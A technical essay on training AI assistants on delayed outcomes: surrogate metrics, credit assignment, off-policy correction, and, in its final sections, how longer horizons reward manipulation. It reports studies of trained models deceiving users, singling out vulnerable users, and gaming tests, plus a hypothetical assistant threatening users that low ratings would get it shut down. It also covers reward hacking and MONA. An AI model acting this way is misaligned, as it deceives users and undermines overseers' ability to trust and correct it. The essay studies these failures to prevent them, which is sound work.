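Developers cannot rely on statistical tests alone to warn them of a bad estimate. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, tested seven estimation methods, partly on data from an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. The surrogate index was off by 24.9%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time. A diagnostic test for this kind of failure flagged a problem in 11% of trials.

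Chen recommends a method that uses late outcomes as soon as some users have them. Let $D$ be the difference in actual benefit between versions among users who have reached day 90. Let $\hat{D}_{90}$ be the predicted difference among the same users, and $\hat{D}_{\text{all}}$ the predicted difference among everyone. The estimate is

$$\hat{\tau} = D + \lambda\,(\hat{D}_{\text{all}} - \hat{D}_{90}),$$

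where $\lambda$ sets how much to rely on the predictions. In the day-3 example, both predicted differences are 4 points on average, so they cancel and leave the true loss of 3.5. The predictions can reduce noise but can't turn the loss into a gain.

For this to work, the users who have reached day 90 must resemble the rest, and they may not if different kinds of people joined later. There must also be enough late outcomes. In one of Chen's tests, with 30,000 users but very few purchases, intervals meant to contain the true effect 95% of the time did so only 85% of the time.

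The schedule has to account for the delay. If the developer updates the assistant every week, about a dozen more versions will be out before users of the first one reach day 90. The developer should therefore limit how far training on the index can change the assistant between checks, and keep the last version that passed. For the job-search assistant, a reasonable schedule would be:

| When | What to check | What to do if it fails |
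|---|---|---|
| Before training | Whether the index ranks versions correctly in past randomized experiments that the developer did not use to fit it | Don't use the index as a reward |
| Day 3 after each update | Whether an early measurement left out of the reward improved too, such as applications sent | Read conversations for pressure and pause training |
| Day 30 | Whether users who completed a plan are still acting on it | Return to the last version that passed |
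| Day 90, then weekly as more users reach it | Actual benefit by version, both overall and among completers and non-completers separately | Stop using the index and refit it on the new outcomes |
| Every three months, and after any major change to the assistant or its users | Whether the 70% and 30% still hold | Refit the index and repeat the first check |
| After one year | Whether users randomly assigned to the new version are still better off than those assigned to the old one | Choose a later outcome than day 90 |

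The past experiments in the first check should resemble the changes the developer plans to make. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix researchers tested their choice of a new proxy metric on 123 past experiments similar to those they expected to run. Even a good collection may contain few harmful versions, because companies tend to stop those early. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few such experiments are valuable for checking a surrogate.

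The day-90 check needs enough users to detect a fall in benefit among completers before the fall cancels the predicted gain. In the example, this happens when the share who benefit drops from 70% to 62%. About 700 completers per version would be enough to measure the fall to within 5 percentage points. As with a simulator, the developer should also check groups of users separately, because an assistant might help experienced job seekers finish good plans while pressing first-time job seekers to tick the box. *PROXIMA* (2026) offers a method for scoring how reliable a proxy is and finding the groups for which it fails.

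## Training on rewards that arrive late

A developer that collects day-90 outcomes to check a surrogate can also use them as training rewards. But by day 90, a job seeker may have had 20 conversations with the assistant, and the outcome doesn't show which of them helped. Working out which earlier action caused a later reward is called *credit assignment*. The developer may also have replaced the model by then, so the outcomes would come from conversations with the old model.

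### One reward for many actions

Reinforcement learning changes the assistant's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected reward $J$. The simplest formula for that direction, REINFORCE, is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; R\Big].$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, including the conversation so far, $a_t$ is the assistant's reply, and $R$ is the total reward. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change in the parameters that makes that reply more likely. Every reply gets the same $R$, so if the user finds a job, training reinforces the useless replies along with the useful ones. The method still works on average because useful replies turn up more often in successes than in failures, while the effects on useless replies cancel out, though only over many cases.

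Later events that have nothing to do with the advice make this slower. Suppose a user's score for the month adds up 20 independent events, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and the assistant's restaurant recommendation affected only one of them. The other 19 don't change the expected gradient, but their variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = 20\,\sigma^2.$$

The standard error of an average over $n$ users is then $\sqrt{20\sigma^2/n}$. To get the same precision, the developer needs 20 times as many users when asking "How was your month?" as when asking "How was the restaurant?"

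The factor of 20 depends on the events being independent and equally variable. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives a rough figure of 100 times more noise per action in a 100-turn task than in a single-turn one. Zhang later cautions that no such multiplier holds universally, because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the actions are related.

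### What a small effect costs

Even with a single event, small improvements take many outcomes to detect. To tell a success rate of $p_1$ from one of $p_2$, the developer needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

outcomes for each version. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). The last column assumes that 10% of users answer the follow-up and that those who answer are typical:

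| Success rates | Outcomes needed per version | Users to contact per version |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 385 | 3,850 |
| 55% and 50% | 1,560 | 15,600 |
| 52% and 50% | 9,800 | 98,000 |
| 51% and 50% | 39,200 | 392,000 |

A model can learn from many weak signals combined, even when no single comparison is conclusive. But if the outcomes contain too little information to tell two kinds of advice apart, what the model learns will mostly reflect chance. Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many outcomes, so reducing the noise is usually worth doing before collecting more data.

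### Discounting

The easiest way to reduce noise is to give later events less weight. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9 per event, the variance of the 20-event score falls from $20\sigma^2$ to about $5.2\sigma^2$. If the advice affects the first event, the developer needs about a quarter as many cases.

If it affects the last event, discounting means the developer needs about 14 times as many cases. That event now has a weight of only 0.135, so the effect shrinks far more than the noise does.

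As in simulations, discounting biases training toward early benefits, and more data can't remove this bias. Advice that gains the user 1 point immediately is rewarded more than advice that gains 3 points at the last event, because those 3 points are discounted to 0.4.

### Baselines and value functions

A *baseline* reduces noise without this bias. The developer replaces $R$ with $R - b(s_t)$, where $b(s_t)$ is the reward expected in situation $s_t$ and does not depend on the assistant's reply. Subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged because making some replies more likely makes others less likely, so the effects of subtracting the same amount for every reply cancel out.

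Suppose half the users are experienced job seekers, 80% of whom find work, and half are first-time job seekers, 20% of whom do. Without a baseline, the variance of the outcome is 0.25. Subtracting each group's average lowers the variance to 0.16 and reduces the number of outcomes needed to detect a 5-point improvement from 1,560 to about 1,000. GRPO computes its baseline from repeated attempts at the same task, but the baseline for advice to real users has to come from similar users.

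A baseline removes differences between users but still gives all of a user's 20 conversations the same credit. To separate them, a developer can train a *value function* $V(s)$, which predicts the eventual reward from the situation so far. Each step then has a prediction error,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

which is positive when things look better after the step than before it. *Generalized advantage estimation*, the usual choice with PPO, credits step $t$ with

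$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The setting $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the credit depends on the actual outcome, including its noise. At 0, the credit depends only on how the prediction changed over one step, which is less noisy but carries over any errors in $V$. A low $\lambda$ also lets the developer train before the outcome arrives, but $V$ is then a surrogate and can fail as other surrogates do.

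Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) object in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* that such methods use time as a stand-in for relevance, giving an action more credit the closer it is to a reward. If a practice interview in week 2 led to a job in week 12, most of the credit may go to whatever the assistant said in week 11.

### RUDDER and return redistribution

RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2019, moves the reward back to the step where the outcome became more likely. The developer trains a model on finished cases to predict the final reward from the record up to any point. As Zhang gives the formula, the credit for step $t$ is the change in that prediction:

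$$c_t = \hat{R}(s_{0:t}) - \hat{R}(s_{0:t-1}).$$

For a job seeker who eventually gets an offer, the result might be:

| Event | Predicted chance of a job afterward | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 30% | – |
| Assistant reviews the CV | 35% | +5 points |
| Assistant runs a practice interview | 60% | +25 points |
| Assistant suggests what to wear | 60% | 0 |
| Employer makes an offer | 100% | +40 points |

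The credits add up to 70 points, the difference between the first prediction and the outcome. If the employer had rejected this user, the practice interview would still have earned 25 points and the last row would have been −60. Luck at the end therefore doesn't change the credit for earlier advice.

The method depends on a good prediction model, which needs many finished cases to train on. It also credits the assistant for good news that the assistant didn't cause. If a user mentions during the CV review that a former boss wants to hire them, the predicted chance of a job jumps, and the method attributes the increase to the review. The developer can reduce this problem by making one prediction just before each reply and another just after the user has acted on it, but the user may still hear good news in between.

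### Hindsight credit assignment

Harutyunyan and colleagues reverse the usual question. Instead of predicting what an action will lead to, they ask how likely it is, given what happened later, that the assistant had taken that action. Let $\pi(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the assistant takes action $a$ in situation $x$, and let $h_k(a \mid x, y)$ be the probability that it took $a$, given that situation $y$ followed $k$ steps later. By Bayes' rule,

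$$\frac{h_k(a \mid x, y)}{\pi(a \mid x)} = \frac{P(y \text{ after } k \text{ steps} \mid x, a)}{P(y \text{ after } k \text{ steps} \mid x)}.$$

A ratio above 1 means that the action made $y$ more likely. The *advantage* of an action, meaning how much better it is than the assistant's average behavior in that situation, is then

$$A(x,a) = r(x,a) - \bar{r}(x) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 1}\Big(\frac{h_k(a \mid x, X_k)}{\pi(a \mid x)} - 1\Big)\gamma^k R_k\Big],$$

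where $r(x,a)$ is the expected immediate reward, $\bar{r}(x)$ is its average over the assistant's possible actions, and $X_k$ and $R_k$ are the situation and reward $k$ steps later.

Suppose the assistant suggests a practice interview to a random half of users. Of those, 60% find a job, compared with 40% of the rest. Among users who found a job, 60% had received the suggestion, so the ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Assume a reward of 1 for a job and no discounting. Half of all users find a job, so the advantage is 0.5 × (1.2 − 1) = 0.1. This is correct, because the suggestion raises the chance of a job from the average of 50% to 60%.

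Now suppose the score also includes whether the user enjoyed a holiday. Users who enjoyed one were no more likely than others to have received the suggestion, so the ratio is 1 and the holiday drops out of the formula. Ordinary REINFORCE would have included it as noise. Each outcome also provides information about actions the assistant didn't take, because the developer can calculate the ratio for those too.

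The developer has to learn $h$ from data, and the learned $h$ can be misleading if $x$ leaves out something important. If the assistant had suggested practice interviews mainly to motivated users and their motivation wasn't recorded, the effect of that motivation would appear in the ratio as an effect of the suggestion. Zhang proves that when the record omits such facts, even perfect knowledge of the recorded conversations, actions and outcomes may not be enough to tell whether an action helped or harmed.

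### The 2026 variance results

COCOA, an earlier version of the method, calculates $h$ from later rewards instead of later situations. A detailed description of a later situation often reveals which action came before it, whether or not the action mattered, and calculating $h$ from situations then makes the method as noisy as REINFORCE. But COCOA applies the hindsight ratio only to later rewards, which leaves immediate rewards as noisy as before. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces R-HCA, which applies the ratio to both.

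For a single decision with a perfect hindsight model, the researchers prove that

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{g}_{\text{COCOA}}) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat{g}_{\text{R-HCA}}) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat{g}_{\text{COCOA}} \mid S, R)\big],$$

where $\hat{g}$ is the estimated gradient, $S$ the situation and $R$ the reward. The last term can't be negative, so R-HCA is never noisier. In a test with two actions whose average rewards differed by 1 point and whose noise had a standard deviation of 5, the variance fell from 5.99 to 0.11.

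A perfect hindsight model in this test already contains the average reward of each action, which is what the learner has to estimate, so the result doesn't mean that a developer would need 54 times fewer outcomes. The experiments in which the model had to be learned are more informative.

In one of these, only the first of 50 actions mattered, and random rewards followed it at almost every step. R-HCA learned faster than COCOA and actor–critic methods, the standard approach, which trains a value function alongside the policy. In another, the player moved a paddle to catch a falling fruit, and the researchers varied how early the paddle froze and how noisy the rewards were before the end. When the paddle froze after 4 steps and the noise was high, the actor–critic method failed almost entirely, while R-HCA did well.

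### When ordinary baselines remain better

The same experiments show when hindsight isn't worth using. With less noise, the actor–critic method did best for nearly every freezing time. It also learned slightly faster at balancing a pole, where feedback is immediate, and did far better at landing a simulated spacecraft. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the landing reward depended on too many things, including speed, tilt and leg contact, for the hindsight model to identify which action was responsible.

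Advice resembles both kinds of task. The outcome comes late, after many unrelated events, which favors hindsight. But whether someone finds a job depends on many causes, which makes the hindsight model hard to learn. A developer should therefore start with a baseline from similar users and keep a hindsight method only if it ranks advice better than the baseline in held-out randomized data. For advice whose result appears in the same conversation, such as a fix for a spreadsheet, an ordinary value function is probably enough.

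### Looking back over a finished task

Another way to assign credit is to have a language model read the record of a finished task and judge which step decided the outcome. Several methods published in 2026 do this for AI agents.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applied Harutyunyan and colleagues' idea to language agents with a method called HCAPO. Estimating $h$ is the hard part. *GraphHCA* (2026) explains that the original method trained a separate model for this, whereas HCAPO adds the outcome to the prompt and uses the agent's own language model to score each action again.

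In *RELACE*, Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) point out that an action can score highly in hindsight simply because it was always likely. Their method scores each action with and without the outcome, multiplies the final reward by the ratio of the two scores, and then compares actions that different attempts took in the same situation. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, leaving out the score without the outcome lowered success from 79.4% to 75.8%. If a failed attempt earned no reward, the method can't pick out its worst step, because zero times any ratio is zero. The researchers also say that the ratios measure relevance, not causation.

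Retrospective in-context learning uses written feedback instead. In *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026), a reflector like AdviSD's reads what happened after each step and writes advice for that step. The researchers put the advice in the agent's prompt and measure how much the probability of each action changes:

$$A(s,a) \;\propto\; \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s, \text{feedback})}{\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

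If the feedback makes an action more likely, the action gets positive credit. In a small game where the player must fetch a key and then open a door, this method estimated the true advantages with about 100 times fewer samples than averaging the results of repeated attempts. On four tasks in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, agents trained this way eventually did about as well as agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but needed far less experience.

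The researchers also prove that any change in the agent's probabilities matches the advantages under some reward. This supports the method less than it seems to, because it is also true of changes caused by bad feedback. The method works only if the reflector understands the task, as it evidently did in the task with a key and a door.

In *HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the agent's own model reads the whole of a failed attempt, chooses up to three steps where the attempt went wrong and writes a correction for each. As in AdviSD, the agent then learns from a copy of itself that sees the corrections, but it learns only at those steps.

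Giving an agent feedback just before the faulty step raised its success on BFCL v3, a test of calling software functions over several turns, by 8.7 points, compared with 2.7 points when the same feedback came at the start of the task. HINT-SD also took less than half as much time per training step as a method that gave feedback on every turn.

The table compares RELACE and HINT-SD with GRPO, which gives every step of an attempt the same credit. AppWorld, in the last row, is a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps.

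| Method and test | Success | Success with GRPO | Best other trained method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RELACE, ALFWorld | 96.4% | 77.9% | 92.7% |
| RELACE, WebShop | 79.4% | 71.4% | 78.7% |
| HINT-SD, BFCL v3 | 41.9% | 31.6% | 30.8% |
| HINT-SD, AppWorld | 18.5% | 7.5% | 9.7% |

The RELACE figures are for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and the HINT-SD figures for one with 4 billion. Chakrabarti and Indurthi took the scores for GRPO and the other comparison methods from earlier papers, so differences in setup may explain part of the gains they report. The 0.8-point lead on WebShop is well within the variation between training runs. In the same comparison, HCAPO scored 68.5% on WebShop, lower than GRPO, so using hindsight doesn't guarantee an improvement.

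All these tasks end within minutes or hours, and a program can check whether the agent succeeded. RELACE capped attempts at 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop. Zhang finds that researchers have mostly tested credit assignment on tasks of 5 to 30 turns, and calls the problem largely unsolved when the reward is uncertain, subjective or delayed indefinitely.

The record of an agent's task contains most of what affected the result, but a job seeker's conversations leave out nearly everything that happened in the 90 days. If the user lost a new job because the company closed, a reflector that reads only the conversations may still find a "decisive" mistake in them. The developer should let the reflector answer that no step was responsible, and ask users what else affected the outcome.

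### Relabeling goals is a different method

*Hindsight relabeling* turns a failed attempt at one goal into a successful example of another. It resembles hindsight feedback only in name. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train robots. If a robot puts the wrong object in a bowl, a model relabels the attempt as a success at moving that object. On a physical robot arm, this raised the success rate from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, while GRPO reached 22%.

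Relabeling helps the robot because moving the wrong object is practice for moving the right one. It doesn't identify which action caused the result. For most advice, relabeling would be a mistake because it would count a failure as a success. For example, if a user wanted a job and ended up with a new hobby instead, the job search still failed.

### Whether outcomes are inherently harder to learn from

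If a developer could score every step, none of this would be necessary. It might seem that learning from final outcomes must therefore take vastly more data. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain assumptions it doesn't. They fit a reward for each step so that the rewards in each past case add up to the recorded total, then train on the fitted rewards as if someone had measured them. For any new policy $\pi$, the error in its estimated total reward is at most of the order of

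$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of past cases, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of reward functions under consideration and $\delta$ the chance that the guarantee fails. The coverage measure $C$ is the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes some action in some situation to how often the old data include that action there.

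Learning from outcomes is thus no harder statistically than learning from steps, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps, $H$. Those factors can still be large. To keep this bound the same, the number of cases has to grow with $H^3$, which is 8,000 for 20 steps. The bound is a worst case, so a developer might need far fewer cases in practice.

The theorem also assumes that the correct reward function is among the candidates and that the old data cover what the new policy will do. The second assumption is hard to meet for conversations. Coverage is easiest when many histories lead to the same situation, such as the same position in a game. If the situation includes the whole conversation, almost every situation is unique, and $C$ can become very large. A developer would have to describe situations more simply, for example by the user's experience and the stage of the job search, without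 leaving out anything that affects the result.

The theorem is about learning from existing data, while *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that has to collect its own. The paper gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes if a fixed set of data could in principle cover everything the possible policies would do. But outcomes are sometimes much harder to learn from than a reward for each step, even when there are few steps. The paper constructs a two-step problem in which the number of cases needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the reward. With a reward for each step, it grows only with the square of the number of parameters.

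### Learning from a replaced model's outcomes

Suppose the developer now has 1,000 outcomes from the model of three months ago and wants to know how well a new model would have done. If the old model recorded the probability of each action it took, the developer can correct for the difference with *importance weights*:

$$\hat{J}_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

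Say the old model suggested a practice interview to 20% of users and the new one would suggest it to 60%. Each old case with the suggestion gets a weight of 3, and each case without it gets a weight of 0.5. If 60% of users with the suggestion find a job and 40% of the others do, the estimate for the new model is

$$0.2 \times 3 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 52\%,$$

which is correct.

But the weights make the estimate noisier, because a few cases count for much more than the rest. In this example, 1,000 old outcomes provide about as much information as 500 new ones. If a user has 20 conversations and the models differ this much in each, the weights multiply, and about a million old outcomes provide as much information as one new one. Jia and colleagues note that researchers usually consider ratios over whole sequences of actions prohibitively large.

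The problem is worse if the developer calculates the weights from the exact wording. If the new model is only 5% more likely to write each of the 200 tokens in an answer, that answer gets a weight of about 17,000. Capping the weights makes the estimate more stable but biases it toward the old model's behavior. PPO's usual limit on the size of each update doesn't solve this either, because it is relative to the model that generated the latest data, which here is three months old.

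No weighting of past outcomes can show the effect of advice that the old model never gave. Importance weights also correct for changes only in the assistant. If employers have stopped hiring in the past three months, outcomes from before then will overstate how well either model's advice would work now.

Hindsight methods have the same difficulty. The probability $h$ depends on how often the assistant took each action. Ramesh and colleagues therefore warn that developers have to retrain the hindsight model as the policy changes and can't rely on data from earlier versions. With a 90-day delay, all the data come from earlier versions. A developer could fit $h$ separately to each version's records, but would then learn how good each action was when that version handled all the later conversations.

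It is usually more practical to train a reward model on the old outcomes and use it to score the new model's answers. This avoids importance weights, since the reward model only has to predict how a given answer turns out for a given user. The reward model can still be wrong about answers unlike those in the old data, so updates between outcome checks should stay small, as with a surrogate.

To make old outcomes more useful, the developer should store the model version and the probability of each kind of advice with every conversation, and randomly vary the advice when several options seem equally good. With this variation, the old data will include more of the advice that later versions might give. The developer can also keep a small random group of users on the previous version, if it isn't known to be worse, to see whether a change in outcomes comes from the new model or from the job market.

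## Keeping a longer horizon from rewarding manipulation

Credit assignment identifies the advice that led to a good score, but a good score doesn't always mean the advice helped. If a developer rewards an assistant for how satisfied users are after 90 days, the assistant can earn the reward by helping them or by changing what satisfies them. The *feedback horizon* is how long after an action events still count toward its reward. Critics of training on outcomes worry that a longer feedback horizon gives an assistant more to gain from manipulation.

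### The objection, premise by premise

The argument goes like this:

1. A later rating depends on what happened, what the user now wants and what the user chooses to report.
2. An assistant can influence all of these, and a longer feedback horizon gives it more chances to do so.
3. Training reinforces whatever raises the rating, whether or not the developer would approve of the method.
4. With some users, influencing the rating is easier than giving better advice.

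Training on later ratings will therefore sometimes teach manipulation.

An AI tutor rewarded for a student's exam result could explain the material better, or it could get a better result by persuading the student to take an easier exam. An assistant rewarded for users' survey ratings could change what they report about the outcome by telling them, just before the survey, that a low rating would get it shut down.

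Manipulation is harder to recognize when it changes what the user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant is rewarded for her future satisfaction and learns in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made her first request. Her high rating is sincere, so asking her again later may not reveal a problem.

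Ratings clearly depend on all these things, and training reinforces whatever raises them, but it is less certain how often manipulation is the easier way to do so. A shop's chatbot is unlikely to convince a customer that a television displays 8K once the customer has seen that it doesn't. Manipulation is easier for a chatbot that gives relationship advice, because the user's own opinion is often the main measure of success.

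### When manipulation pays only in the long run

Immediate ratings also reward some manipulation, since flattery works right away. To show that later ratings add a danger, critics need an example of manipulation that is rewarded only over a longer horizon, and Carroll and colleagues give one.

Let $\theta_t$ be the user's state of mind at step $t$, including preferences and beliefs, and let $R_{\theta_t}$ be the rating that a user in that state would give. If the user's opinion at each step determines the reward for that step, the total over $H$ steps is

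$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but seeing one would turn him into a believer. He would rate the first one −100 and each later one 100. If leaving him alone scores 0, showing him one at every step scores

$$-100 + 100\,(H-1) = 100\,(H-2).$$

A system that optimizes for one step would lose 100 by converting Bob, so it leaves him alone. A system that optimizes for ten steps would gain 800 by converting him. A single follow-up rating has the same problem, because Bob gives it after he has been converted.

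Carroll and colleagues show that, under weak conditions, optimizing such ratings over a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to influence the user. They also show that shortening the horizon can create other incentives to influence the user. For example, the false claim about 8K raises the rating only if the user gives it before the television arrives.

### Training that singled out vulnerable users

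In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training produces such strategies. They trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in conversations about personal problems, bookings, risky choices and politics. The model had already received safety training and at first behaved well in almost all of these conversations. Within a few rounds, it learned to manipulate or deceive users, or to agree with them however extreme their views. For example, when a booking failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded.

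The researchers also ran the conversations about personal problems with only some users open to harmful influence. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from cues about their background and treated everyone else properly.

Some arithmetic shows why targeting can pay. Suppose manipulation raises vulnerable users' ratings by 2 points but lowers everyone else's by 0.1. Manipulating everyone changes the average rating by

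$$0.02 \times 2 - 0.98 \times 0.1 = -0.058,$$

so training discourages it. Manipulating only the vulnerable 2% raises the average by 0.04. The developer would hardly notice such a small change, but training would reinforce the behavior in the conversations where it works.

The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

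These experiments show that training can teach a model to manipulate users, but not how often this happens in real products. Models simulated the users, and the researchers designed the feedback so that some users would reward harmful answers. The descriptions of vulnerable users also implied that they were gullible or overdependent, which may have made them easier to recognize than real vulnerable users.

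Most of the ratings were immediate, too. The case closest to hindsight feedback was the advice on risky choices, in which the simulated user acted on the advice and then continued the conversation. Users who made the harmful choice had a good experience at first and gave higher ratings afterward, so the assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. A developer could still create the same incentive by collecting ratings after the benefits of a choice have appeared but before the harm has.

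Researchers still train assistants on simulated users' ratings. Naous and colleagues rewarded their assistant for its average rating across all turns of a conversation. An early reply could therefore earn reward by making the simulated user rate later replies more generously, and their check of task requirements would not reveal this.

### Conversations that change later preferences

Ordinary conversations with an assistant can change what people want, even when nobody has trained the assistant to do so. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall an emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to talk with one or the other for five minutes. Afterward, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared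 with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect also appeared among people who had originally wanted a human.

A longer experiment, in collaboration with OpenAI, included 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they liked. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to discuss personal issues:

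| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The change depended on the topic, so repeating the survey can't explain it. People whose assistant more often validated their feelings were also more likely to choose an AI afterward, but the researchers did not randomize the validation.

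A change in preference isn't necessarily harmful. In the shorter experiments, people found the AI more supportive than they had expected, so some may have corrected a mistaken belief. The researchers also measured stated preferences, not whom people turned to. The longer experiment enrolled 2,539 people, but the analysis covers only those who kept up the daily conversations and completed the surveys.

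Even with follow-up ratings, it matters which outcome the developer rewards. If an assistant is rewarded when users want to talk to it again, personal conversations can raise the reward by making users less interested in talking to other people. Shi and colleagues suggest that assistants should also encourage users to seek human support, but training on that reward could make assistants less likely to do so.

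### Rewarding consequences or supervising the process

Researchers disagree about whether to accept this risk. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems should learn mainly from consequences. They object to rewards based on human *prejudgment*, in which an expert judges an action without seeing its consequences, because a system trained this way can't discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. They would instead use *grounded* rewards, which come from the system's environment. For example, a system could be rewarded for a cake recipe when the user reports that the cake was tasty, and a health assistant's reward might combine resting heart rate, sleep and activity. Hindsight ratings from real users are grounded in this sense.

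To keep such a system useful, they propose a network that selects and combines measurements to suit the user's goal. The user's satisfaction would serve as feedback to correct the network over time. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, they also suggest that continuous interaction could make systems safer, because agents could learn to recognize unintended consequences and adjust.

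Some AI safety researchers reply that this leaves the alignment problem unsolved, because nobody has shown how to write a reward that a very capable system could safely maximize. Choosing better weights for the measurements helps only if some combination of them is safe. A health assistant might improve a user's heart rate, sleep and activity by pressuring them to give up a demanding job they love. Measuring user satisfaction may not reveal the problem either, since Alice was satisfied. Developers can fix many bad rewards after noticing the results, but this stops working if a system becomes able to hide its behavior or resist correction.

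The critics are right that a reward can come from the world without measuring benefit. Silver and Sutton's own examples of grounded signals include likes, visits and profit. But prejudgment is no safer in the television example, because it rewards the lie. The critics' worry is most serious for systems that can plan to evade their developers' oversight, and less serious for a shop's chatbot whose sales a developer can check.

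The research organization Ought argued in 2022 for supervising the process by which a system reaches its answers. A business adviser trained this way would learn to make decisions that a human supervisor approves in advance, after a thorough evaluation with the help of AI tools, whereas one trained on outcomes would learn to make decisions that produced good returns. Ought's main reasons are that outcomes are difficult or impossible to collect for long-term decisions, and that a capable system will eventually learn to game the outcome measure.

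Ought also expects strong pressure to train whole systems on a final score, because doing so almost always improves that score. In one of its examples, a compromise, the adviser learns from human decisions made in advance, and a model that predicts long-term results only chooses between options that look about equally good. This limits the harm from a faulty prediction, because the supervisor has already judged every option acceptable.

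### How MONA separates foresight from optimization

*Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (MONA; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turns the preference for judging actions in advance into a training method. The paper mainly addresses *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designer wouldn't want, when the hack takes several steps and an early action sets up a later reward.

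Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it chooses an action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ to maximize

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big].$$

The second term adds up later rewards, so an action that corrupts a later evaluation can pay off. MONA removes that term and maximizes

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i) + r^{A}(s_i,a_i).$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how much the action improves future prospects. The assistant can still learn to make long-term investments, but only those whose value the overseer can foresee.

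The overseer may take a long time over the forecast and use a research team or a prediction market, but the approval must not depend on what the action actually leads to. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post also titled *MONA*, rule out approval scores that a developer calculates by working backward from results, which is how the credit assignment methods in the previous section work.

The researchers prove that, at any step, training gives a MONA assistant no incentive to control later situations or rewards. The assistant still has an incentive to make the overseer overrate the current step. MONA therefore doesn't prevent sycophancy or any other manipulation that works within a single step.

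### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods. Only the horizon differed.

In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they covered little of the problem. In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision based on the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the third, a simple grid game, the player was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected the block going in, but a player who obstructed the camera could score twice.

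| Setting | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and code | Wrote trivial tests and code that did badly on separate, high-quality tests | Earned less reward in training but wrote better code |
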